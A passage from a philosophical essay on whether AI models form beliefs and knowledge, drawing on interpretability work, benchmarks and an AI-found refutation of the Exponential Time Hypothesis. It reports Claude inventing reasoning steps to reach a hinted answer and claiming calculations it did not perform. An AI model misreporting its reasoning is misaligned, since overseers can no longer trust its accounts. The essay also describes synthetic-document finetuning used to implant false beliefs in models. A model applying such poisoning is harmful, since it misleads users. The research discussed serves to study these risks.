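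AI models did much worse than people on IntPhys2, a harder set of tests that adds moving cameras, changing light and more natural obstacles. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a version of V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children, to test whether earlier models had lacked a child's view of the world. It scored 50 percent on IntPhys2. Three other models, including one trained on more than a million hours of video, scored between 52 and 54 percent, compared with 96 percent for people.

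Su and colleagues also noticed that, within each pair of videos, the models' measured surprise rose and fell similarly whether the events were possible or impossible. Small, perhaps accidental differences could therefore decide which video counted as more surprising. Bogartz and colleagues raised a similar worry about infants' looking times. Anything that makes a video hard to predict will also raise V-JEPA's prediction error, so a high error is at best indirect evidence of an expectation about the ball.

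V-JEPA matches people on IntPhys when we compare only inputs and outputs, but similar models fail to match people even at that level on IntPhys2. We can't infer much about the algorithm from either result, since many different procedures could produce the same prediction. To compare V-JEPA with people in more detail, researchers would have to find out whether it keeps a record of the ball while the ball is hidden, just as Feucht and colleagues found that Llama computes 14 as an intermediate step toward the answer "February".

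Even if V-JEPA did keep such a record and used it just as an infant does, its expectations would still come from training, whereas Boyce and Moon suppose that Billy's belief about the hidden ball is unlearned. This difference in origin would not matter on Lyons's standard, but it might matter to proper functionalists.

### Seven claimed differences in judgment

Adding numbers and tracking balls are narrow tasks, but people also ask language models to judge much messier matters, such as whether a news story is credible. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that even when a model's judgments resemble ours, it reaches them in a fundamentally different way. They divide human judgment into seven stages and claim that language models differ from people at every one.

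| Stage | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Begin with perception and social experience | Begin with text |
| Parsing | Pick out objects, people and intentions | Cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words |
| Experience | Use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology | Use statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values that guide them | Have no aims or preferences |
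| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on surface correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice their own uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Cannot do so, and must always produce an answer |
| Value | Make judgments that reflect who they are and what is at stake | Predict text, with nothing at stake |

The paper is a perspective article and reports no new experiment. It draws on Loru and colleagues' *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) for the idea that models produce plausible wording instead of evaluating evidence. But several of the paper's claims can be compared with the experiments on addition and video.

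The best-supported difference between how models and people reach answers is in parsing. GPT-5 receives a long number in groups of three digits, counted from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. People who use commas group the digits from the right and write 12,345,678. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added long numbers significantly more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, which is when the two groupings coincide. How the model receives its input therefore seems to affect how reliable it is.

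The claim about experience is partly right. Garrido and colleagues also asked two models that had learned mainly from text, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-7B, which of two videos was impossible. Both did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA, which had learned from video, did much better, which suggests that what a system learns from makes a large difference. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-7B are now old models.

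Almost by definition, models that receive only text lack the grounding that people have. Quattrociocchi and colleagues admit that some models now take in images and sound, but they call this access derivative because the models do not explore the world with a body. Su and colleagues also suspect that exploration matters, since children may learn about objects partly by relating what they see to their own movements. But a person sitting still can learn a great deal by watching, so not every perceptual belief requires exploration.

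Claude can withhold an answer, which is evidence against the claim that models must always answer. Anthropic found that Claude's default response to a question is to say that it does not have enough information. When a question is about someone Claude recognizes, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, internal activity that marks a known name suppresses this default and Claude answers. When the researchers artificially activated this signal for "Michael Batkin", a name Claude did not recognize, it said that he plays chess.

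Claude's ability to monitor what it knows is limited. It sometimes fails when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, and Claude then makes something up. Claude's accounts of its own reasoning are also unreliable. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that models lack some of the self-knowledge people have, but wrong to say that models "lack metacognition entirely".

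None of these experiments tests whether models have goals or anything at stake. That question may not matter much to a reliabilist, and a system without wishes would at least be free of wishful thinking. Yet models can do something resembling wishful thinking. When the researchers gave Claude a hard problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up steps that led to the hinted answer.

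The seven stages also have a more general weakness as a way of comparing processes, because words such as "reasoning", like "deduction", cover many procedures. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that people and models often produce the same outputs, but claim that they use different algorithms. To show this for a particular judgment, one would have to find out how the person and the model each reached it, as psychologists and AI researchers have begun to do for addition.

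### Do models have any means of forming or revising beliefs?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that language models do not have "any internal mechanisms for forming, holding, or revising beliefs at all". If so, no language model knows anything.

Their argument begins with how a model produces text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. They describe this as a random walk through a network of words, in which the model favors likely continuations whether or not they are true. They conclude that no part of the model could test a claim or withdraw it.

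Describing a model's output as a series of words, each with a certain probability given the words before it, leaves out how the model computes those probabilities, which is where any beliefs would have to be found. We could describe a person's conversation in the same way. The description might be accurate, but it would not show that the person has no beliefs.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a "redescription fallacy": inferring from a model's initial training, which rewards it for predicting tokens, that predicting tokens is all it does. They reply that most models receive further training, and that the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. To find out what else a model can do, we have to examine it after training.

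In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found activity representing the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which then combined with the separate fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Claude's answer therefore depended on an intermediate representation of which state was in question, and was not simply memorized.

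This is at least part of what one would expect of a mechanism for forming beliefs. The activity for Texas presumably lasts only while Claude works on the question, but the link between Texas and Austin came from training, so it must be stored in the weights. Claude therefore seems to have some mechanism for holding information too. The experiment does not settle whether such states are beliefs, because that depends on the criteria for belief.

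It is less clear whether models can revise beliefs as people do. When researchers replace Texas with California in a model's internal state, they make the change themselves, and the model has not reconsidered anything. A model changing its answer when a user objects would not be enough evidence of revision either, because it might change its answer after any objection, good or bad. A better test would give the model both good and bad reasons to change its answer, and check whether only the good ones changed the internal states on which the answer depends. Claude sometimes works backwards from a hint instead of following the evidence, but people do this too, and they can still revise their beliefs on other occasions.

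The claim that models have no internal means of forming beliefs therefore seems too strong, while the claim about revising them remains open. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves recommend testing whether a system's conclusions change when causes change or only follow surface associations. This is a sensible proposal to answer the question by experiment rather than infer the answer from how models produce text.

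### Different processes on the same kind of chip

People and AI models are made of different materials, but they also learn from different things, receive different inputs and take different steps to reach an answer. A difference in how they add numbers or track objects is therefore not yet evidence that silicon causes it.

Comparisons among AI systems are more informative, because they keep the material the same. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run programs. Without it, the model often failed on long sums. When it could run programs, it usually wrote a short script to do the addition and was far more accurate, and its remaining errors came from not using a script or from copying the result wrongly. The network was the same and presumably ran on the same sort of chip, but the overall process was quite different. A programmer could also make that chip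 add column by column and carry the 1, as people learn to do at school, so Claude's failure to add that way is not due to any inability of silicon.

The video experiments support the same conclusion. An untrained V-JEPA has the same design as a trained one and can run on the same hardware, but it does barely better than chance. The difference comes from the weights, which training sets. What a network learns to predict also seems to matter. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels rather than abstract representations, did only slightly better than untrained networks on the tests where V-JEPA did well, although the two had also learned from different videos.

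A human brain is just as flexible. The students in Ashkenazi and Najjar's study added some numbers column by column and others by rounding. A student can use the same brain to add 54 + 63 column by column and 59 + 63 by rounding, so a difference in method is not enough to infer a difference in material.

To show that silicon itself makes a difference, researchers would need to compare two systems with the same algorithm, training and inputs, one made of neurons and the other of silicon, and find that they formed different beliefs or were right at different rates. None of the experiments on addition, hidden objects or judgment makes this comparison. Some human processes, such as recognizing a friend's face, may use steps that a chip cannot copy. But the networks' poor scores on IntPhys2 are not good evidence for this, because the people who took the test had handled objects and moved among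 them since infancy, while the networks had only watched videos.

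## Attributing beliefs and knowledge to present AI systems

Researchers can trace how a language model arrives at "Austin" without settling whether the model believes that Austin is the capital of Texas. Whether it does depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have three main kinds of theory of belief, which mostly give the same answers about people but can give different answers about language models.

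### Three theories of belief

On a representational theory, to believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland is to have an internal state that represents Warsaw as the capital and plays the right role in thought and action. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* lists five conditions that philosophers have placed on representations and argues that language models meet them all. A representation should carry information about the world, influence behavior, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from something like selection.

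Its main example is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in Othello, a game played on 64 squares. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, so the activity carried information about a board that the model had never seen. The probe's accuracy does not show that the model used this information. To show that, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes, as Anthropic did when it replaced Texas with California.

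Representing something is not enough for believing it. Someone can represent Kraków as Poland's capital in order to deny it, or to write a novel in which it is true. On most theories, whether a representation is a belief depends on how it guides action. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* finds the evidence on this point inconclusive. Models behave in some games as though they had plans, but it is unclear whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

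Dispositional theories define belief by what the believer is inclined to do, not by an internal state. Someone who believes that Warsaw is the capital of Poland will name it when asked, go there to find the parliament, and be surprised by a map that marks Kraków as the capital. In Schwitzgebel's version, the dispositions include feelings such as surprise. A creature can have only some of these dispositions, and then there may be no simple answer to whether it believes. A language model has the verbal dispositions, and a model that can book train tickets has some of the practical ones. It is harder to say whether a model can feel surprise.

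Interpretationists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a creature believes whatever the best overall interpretation of its behavior attributes to it. For Dennett, an interpretation is justified by how well it predicts what the creature will do. Language models meet this standard fairly easily. If we suppose that a model believes Warsaw is Poland's capital, we can predict how it will answer hundreds of questions about embassies, ministries and train routes. If a user asks it to speak as a medieval Pole and it names Kraków, we can say it is playing a part, as an actor does. Davidson would probably have been less willing to attribute beliefs to models, since he denied that Swampman had thoughts because it had no history of dealing with things.

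### Arguments against attributing minds to models

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses "deflationism" for the view that it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to language models. The paper starts from the opposite presumption. If you had exchanged letters for a lifetime with someone coherent, well informed and interested in the conversation, you would conclude that your pen pal had a mind, even if you had never seen them. The paper argues that it would be arbitrary to withdraw this conclusion on learning that the pen pal was a machine, unless there was some special reason to think that appearances were misleading.

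A model's training may give us such a reason. The model learned from texts by people who do have minds, and this could explain its coherent output even if the model has no mind, just as the design of Block's little men explains their screams. The presumption in favor of a mind is therefore weaker for a model than for an unseen pen pal, but it may still be strong enough to put some burden of proof on the deflationist.

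Grzankowski and colleagues examine two ways of trying to meet this burden. The first, which they call the robustness strategy, is to check whether a model that solves a problem can still solve it when the wording changes slightly. If it can't, we should become less confident that it has the ability it seemed to have. Similarly, a tutor will suspect that a student has memorized the answers if the student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.

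They reply that a failure is evidence against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure better. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". But a model may receive the word in three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", so its difficulty may be more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People also make odd and predictable mistakes. Many will answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that it was Noah, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

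This reply is reasonable, but someone defending the view that models have minds could misuse it to invent an excuse for every failure. The explanation therefore needs to yield predictions that can be tested. For example, if a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because of how it receives the word, it should count better when someone types the letters with spaces between them, and the explanation fails if it doesn't.

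The other approach, the etiological strategy, appeals to the origin of a model's behavior. On this approach, if training to predict text fully explains why a model produces the sentence "I believe that Warsaw is the capital", we may not need to suppose that the model believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues think that such arguments tend to assume their conclusion. The Warsaw example comes close to Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy, since training may have produced beliefs as a means of predicting text.

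Grzankowski and colleagues defend a view they call modest inflationism. They hold that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models, because these states can be understood in undemanding terms. They advise more caution about consciousness. It seems right to separate belief from consciousness in this way, but it is less clear that knowledge is undemanding, because a belief may need much more to be warranted than it needs to exist.

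### Standards for finding a belief

If models do have beliefs, researchers would like to read them from their internal activity. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four standards an internal state should meet before we treat it as representing what a model believes.

- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly mark true statements as true, at least on subjects the model has learned about. It need not always do so, because beliefs can be false.
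- **Coherence.** If the state marks "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" as true, it should mark the negation as false. It should also not treat "Warsaw is the capital and lies on the Vistula" as more probable than "Warsaw is the capital".
- **Uniformity.** The same kind of state should mark truth across subjects, so that a probe that works for capitals also works for baking.
- **Use.** The model's behavior should depend on the state.

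No single standard is enough. A probe could be accurate because it detects a state that tracks what most people would say, which is usually true. Researchers could check whether the state tracks truth or popular opinion by using common but false statements that the model has good reason to reject. A probe could also be accurate and uniform while reading information that has no effect on the model's answers.

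The demand for coherence has to be fairly loose, since people have inconsistent beliefs too. It would be odd to deny that someone believes Warsaw is the capital of Poland just because another of her beliefs implies, after many steps, that it isn't.

### Implanting false beliefs

One difficulty in testing these ideas is that a model's apparent beliefs are mostly true, so it is hard to distinguish believing something from repeating what everyone writes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got around this by trying to make models believe things that are false. They used four kinds of claim:

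- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- false but conceivable events before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

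They also compared three ways of implanting a claim. The simplest was to put a persuasive text in the prompt. Another was to edit the weights that link a subject to a fact. For the third, synthetic document finetuning, they had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true. They then trained the target model further on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. In most tests the target was Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights.

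Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth" in three ways. The first was generality. One implanted claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that really believed this should use 450°F when writing software for an oven and account for the higher temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The second was robustness. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The third was whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for ordinary truths.

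| Method | Generality | Robustness | Standard truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Good, except for egregious claims | Poor | Mostly reads the claim as true |
| Editing weights | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | Good, but weaker for egregious claims | Good, but weaker for egregious claims | Mostly reads the claim as true, except for egregious claims |

The model trained on documents about gravity is an example of how a belief can be partial. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A representational theorist may wonder whether the model believed the law was true or false. On a dispositional theory, there may be no further fact about what it believed beyond the situations in which it uses the law and those in which it rejects it.

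In the prompting results, a model that had read a persuasive prompt often gave up the claim under pressure, yet the standard probe still classified the claim as true. The probe may have been detecting what the model was treating as true in that conversation, much as an actor keeps track of what is true in the play. If so, the probe classified ordinary facts accurately but did not measure belief.

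Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe on a smaller model. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 true facts that were not implanted, and looked for any difference in the model's activity that would separate true from false. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't mean that the model disbelieved a claim, because the probe may have picked up traces of quirks in the synthetic documents, such as more words expressing surprise.

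These experiments show less clearly whether models can revise their beliefs. Training on documents changed what the model said and did across many contexts. But encouraging another model, Qwen3-32B, to think longer and more critically made almost no difference to its implanted beliefs, and it rarely changed its answer after settling on one early in its reasoning. The implanted claims were false, but a person who had read tens of thousands of documents stating that cakes bake at 450°F would not give up the belief after a short argument either.

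Belief depth measures belief, not warrant. Suppose researchers invent the story about Johnson and the LIV tour, train a model on it, and then learn that Johnson really did reject an offer in 2022. The model's belief is general and robust, but it is true only by luck, as in a Gettier case. Robustness can even count against warrant. If a model would keep its belief regardless of the evidence, it is like Sam, whose brain lesion prevents him from considering evidence that he has no lesion.

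More recent work makes beliefs easier to implant but harder to measure. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents about as many as 10,000 false claims, each marked this way, and tested it on claims it had not seen. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000.

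The definition is oddly strict. Someone who says "according to the encyclopedia, Warsaw is the capital" usually believes that it is. Citing a source is a sign that the speaker has not absorbed the fact as background knowledge, but not that they disbelieve it. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that they use "believes" in a minimal sense, in which a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does.

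They also translated activity in the model's middle layers into words and counted those like "false" and "mistaken". Such words came up often when the original model processed a false claim but hardly ever in the trained model, which suggests that the trained model was not internally rejecting the claim. Even so, its belief was less robust than one produced by training on documents about that claim alone, and the model abandoned it more often when users pushed back.

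Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt. Its belief rate rose further, but they acknowledge that this makes the rate harder to trust, because they had trained the model on what they were measuring. This is less of a problem for a philosopher who defines belief by dispositions. On that view, if the model has a believer's dispositions, it doesn't matter that someone gave it them on purpose. But the dispositions last only as long as the claim is in the prompt. If a person acted as if cakes baked at 450°F, but only while holding a card that said so, she would seem to be following the card, and we would need a lot of evidence to conclude that she believed it.

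### Knowledge in worms, ants and machines

In the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026, the philosopher L. A. Paul applies the concept of knowledge to worms, ants, people and machines. She allows for "instrumental" belief and knowledge, which do not require a human-like process. In a 2024 paper, Ilker Yildirim and Paul described a language model's instrumental knowledge as knowledge it gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument. They contrasted this with the "worldly" knowledge that people have, and asked how far a language model's knowledge includes a structured model of the world.

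The Othello model seems to have had such a model of a very small and orderly world. The evidence from arithmetic is more mixed. Llama adds 6 and 8 to reach "February", but the larger models that Bie and colleagues tested lost accuracy as numbers got longer. A model can therefore have reliable instrumental knowledge of short sums and much less of long ones. This is a reason to attribute knowledge to models separately for each subject, and perhaps for each range of problems within a subject.

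A philosopher who says that an ant knows the way home may be applying the ordinary concept of knowledge to a new case or replacing it with a weaker one. One test is whether we can still distinguish knowledge from lucky success. Desert ants wander in search of food, keeping track of the distance and direction they have traveled, and then walk straight back toward the nest. If someone moves an ant a few meters before it heads back, it walks the same distance in the same direction as it would have otherwise, and so misses the nest. Suppose a child moves an ant and, without knowing it, puts it down where that walk leads to another entrance to the same nest, so that the ant gets home by luck. If we want to say that this ant did not know the way but an ant left alone would have, we are using a concept very like the one we apply to Wilma and Vivian.

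The distinction is harder to draw for a worm that moves toward a higher concentration of some chemical. The worm may find food reliably, but it is unclear whether anything in it represents where the food is, so there may be nothing in it that is true, by luck or otherwise. Calling its success "knowledge" therefore seems to change the concept. Paul could answer that instrumental belief counts as belief. But then "belief" means something different for the worm than for the person, and we can't assume that what we have learned about warrant applies to both.

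Piccinini and Hetherington's view could cover some of the same cases with fewer changes. They hold that to know a fact is to know how to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact, use it to guide action, and store traces of it. The ant does much of this. A language model can represent Warsaw as the capital of Poland, store the link in its weights and use it when planning a journey. Its representation is less obviously grounded in the fact, because its only contact with Warsaw is through what people have written, though most people who have never been to Poland are in a similar position.

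Neither these views nor CI requires a machine to form beliefs as people do. The more interesting test is a case where a machine gets something right that no human had known.

### A machine-checked proof

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had guided research in theoretical computer science since 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each. A setting of the switches satisfies a rule if it puts at least one of those three in its named position. The task is to determine whether some setting satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero.

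*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new bound. Leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, the number of steps is at most 2 to the power of

constant × *n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, and the hypothesis is false. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶, one half when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, and still one sixteenth when *n* is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

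Running the algorithm could not have shown that it works. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, which is far more than any computer could store. We can check a sample of a model's answers about capital cities against an atlas to see how often the model is right, but there is no such sample for the algorithm, and all the evidence that it works comes from the proof.

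The proof comes with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. Unlike a human referee, Lean has no sense of which steps are suspicious, doesn't get tired, and will reject a proof over a gap that any mathematician could fill in a moment. It is much less likely than a person to accept an invalid proof.

Lean does not know that the hypothesis is false, because it has nothing like a belief about switches and rules on any of the three theories. It does not use the result for anything, and we can predict its behavior perfectly well from its program. Since warrant is a property of beliefs, Lean has no warrant either. It can still help people know that the hypothesis is false, just as a very good thermometer can help people know the temperature.

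The model is a better candidate. It can presumably explain the result, answer questions about it and draw conclusions from it, so on dispositional and interpretationist theories it may well believe that the hypothesis is false. A reliabilist would then ask how often the process behind this belief leads to truth. The answer depends on where we draw the boundaries of the process. Writing down a proof that seems right may not be very reliable, but a process that includes running Lean and seeing that it accepts the proof is extremely reliable. A proper functionalist would also want to know whether training rewarded the model for finding valid proofs or for pleasing its readers.

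Whether the model knew the result also depends on what we mean by "the model". The weights do not change while a model works on a problem, unless someone trains it further, so the discovery would initially have been present only in the activity and notes of the run that made it. Another copy of the model, asked the same day whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, would presumably have said that most experts believed it. If anything knew the result at that point, it was the run and not the model in general. A mathematician who proves a theorem in the morning, by contrast, usually still knows it in the afternoon, in whatever conversation it comes up.

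Anthropic's internal Claude model also found a refutation, and the site hosting Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels it "Human understanding: some parts". According to Xu (2026), in the Chinese-language report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, described the first version OpenAI sent as completely unreadable. A more readable version followed, and within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A specialist who works through one of these simpler proofs can know the result in the traditional way, by seeing why it is true.

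Most people who accept the result have not done this. Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". This kind of dependence is not new. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), posted a week earlier, he admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous results in his field, despite hearing the authors present them. Sometimes, he writes, "you have to trust the authors" and other readers. If he nevertheless knew those results, a person can know a theorem without following its proof.

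A reader who relies on Lean also needs evidence that the formal statement means what people think it means, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes that statement. A mistake in the translation could leave a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Szeider checked the formal statement of OpenAI's result and found it correct. Its bound is slightly weaker than the one in the written proof but still refutes the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models compared the formal version of Anthropic's proof with the printed one, and that the reviewers were other instances of the models that wrote it.

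Copies of a model can make good reviewers, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a mistranslation 10 percent of the time. Two reviewers who make mistakes independently will both overlook it only 1 percent of the time. Copies with exactly the same blind spots will all overlook it 10 percent of the time, however many there are. In practice, the rate for two copies will fall somewhere in between, since they may read the text differently on different runs. In this case the reader also has stronger evidence, because OpenAI's model reached the same conclusion and people have since given simpler proofs.

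Unlike Lean, the run that found the proof may have warrant, if it has beliefs. Some readers have warrant because they follow the argument, and others because they trust people and programs that are trustworthy. Readers also differ in how well they understand the proof. As a student, Fortnow checked every step of an early proof by Johan Håstad but then couldn't explain the idea behind it. In *The Purpose of Proofs*, he asks whether a proof of another famous conjecture would be satisfying if Lean had verified it but nobody could understand it. It probably would not be, but someone dissatisfied with the proof could still know that the conjecture was true.

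### Learning from a system that may know nothing

When a model answers their questions, most people have no proof to consult and simply believe the answer. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others. They leave open whether AI systems have justified beliefs, but suggest that, on a reliabilist approach, a system can give justified *outputs* as long as it reliably tracks the truth. This changes the subject slightly, because Goldman's reliabilist theory is about beliefs, not outputs, and the belief that needs warrant here is the user's.

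On a traditional view of testimony, knowledge passes from speaker to hearer like a bucket of water along a line of people, and nobody can pass on a bucket they don't have. As a principle:

> If someone knows something only because a speaker told them, then the speaker knew it.

If this is right and language models know nothing, nobody can learn that Warsaw is the capital of Poland merely by trusting a model's output.

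The principle resembles one about inference, which epistemologists call counter-closure:

> If someone knows a conclusion only because they inferred it from a premise, then they know the premise.

On both principles, knowledge can only come from knowledge, and philosophers have proposed well-known counterexamples to both. Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but conscientiously teaches it from good sources. Her pupils believe her and seem to learn that human beings evolved, although she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. Ted Warfield's counterexample to counter-closure is a speaker who counts 53 people in the audience and infers that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are actually 52 people, so his premise is false and therefore not knowledge, but he surely knows that he has enough handouts.

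Lackey's example suggests that a reliable statement can pass on knowledge even if the speaker lacks it. Someone could reply that the people who wrote the teacher's sources did know about evolution, and that the teacher merely passed their knowledge along. The same reply works for a model that answers "Warsaw", since the people who wrote its training text knew that Warsaw was the capital of Poland, and the model passes their knowledge to the user, much as a library does.

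This reply does not work for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Nobody knew that the hypothesis was false before October 2026, so the model that found the proof could not have been passing on a writer's knowledge. If that model had no beliefs, then people gained knowledge from a source that had none. A defender of the traditional principle can say that they learned the result from the proof or from Lean's verification of it, not from the model's testimony, and that seems right in this case. A better test would be a model that had been right about every one of a thousand hard conjectures and then announced, without a proof, that another was false. Someone who knew its record would plausibly know that the conjecture was false, whatever was going on inside the model.

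Such a person need not treat the model's answer as testimony. She can use it as we use a reading from a thermometer or fuel gauge, reasoning that the model's answer is that the conjecture is false, that its answers to such questions are nearly always right, and that the conjecture is therefore false. She knows both premises, so her inference respects counter-closure even if the model knows nothing.

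Many users reason less carefully, inferring that the capital must be Warsaw from the premise that the model *knows* its geography. If the model knows nothing, their premise is false, and by counter-closure their conclusion is not knowledge. This result is hard to accept, and Warfield's example shows how to avoid it. The speaker's count of 53 was wrong, but he had good evidence that there were roughly 53 people, which was enough to support his conclusion. Similarly, "the model knows its geography" may be false, but "the model is reliably right about capital cities" is close to it and true. A user who has seen the model give many correct answers about geography has evidence for both.

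The same user may have no such support when she asks when an obscure village was founded. If the model is right about most capitals but fewer than half of such dates, no nearby truth can replace her false premise. Her two beliefs may feel the same to her, and the model's two answers may sound equally confident, but only her belief about the capital could be knowledge.

Implanting false facts in a model also makes it harder to say whether users know the true things it tells them. Suppose that a company trains its model on documents stating that cakes bake at 450°F, and on similar false documents about 200 other subjects, but none about Poland. A user asks for the capital of Poland and the model correctly answers Warsaw. She could easily have asked about one of the altered subjects and believed a falsehood, so she is a little like the traveler who looks at a real barn and might soon be looking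 at a facade. But if the company never alters facts about geography, her belief about Warsaw could not easily have been false. Whether she knows that Warsaw is the capital then depends on how similar another question must be for the model's mistakes about it to count against her knowledge, which is the generality problem applied to the user.
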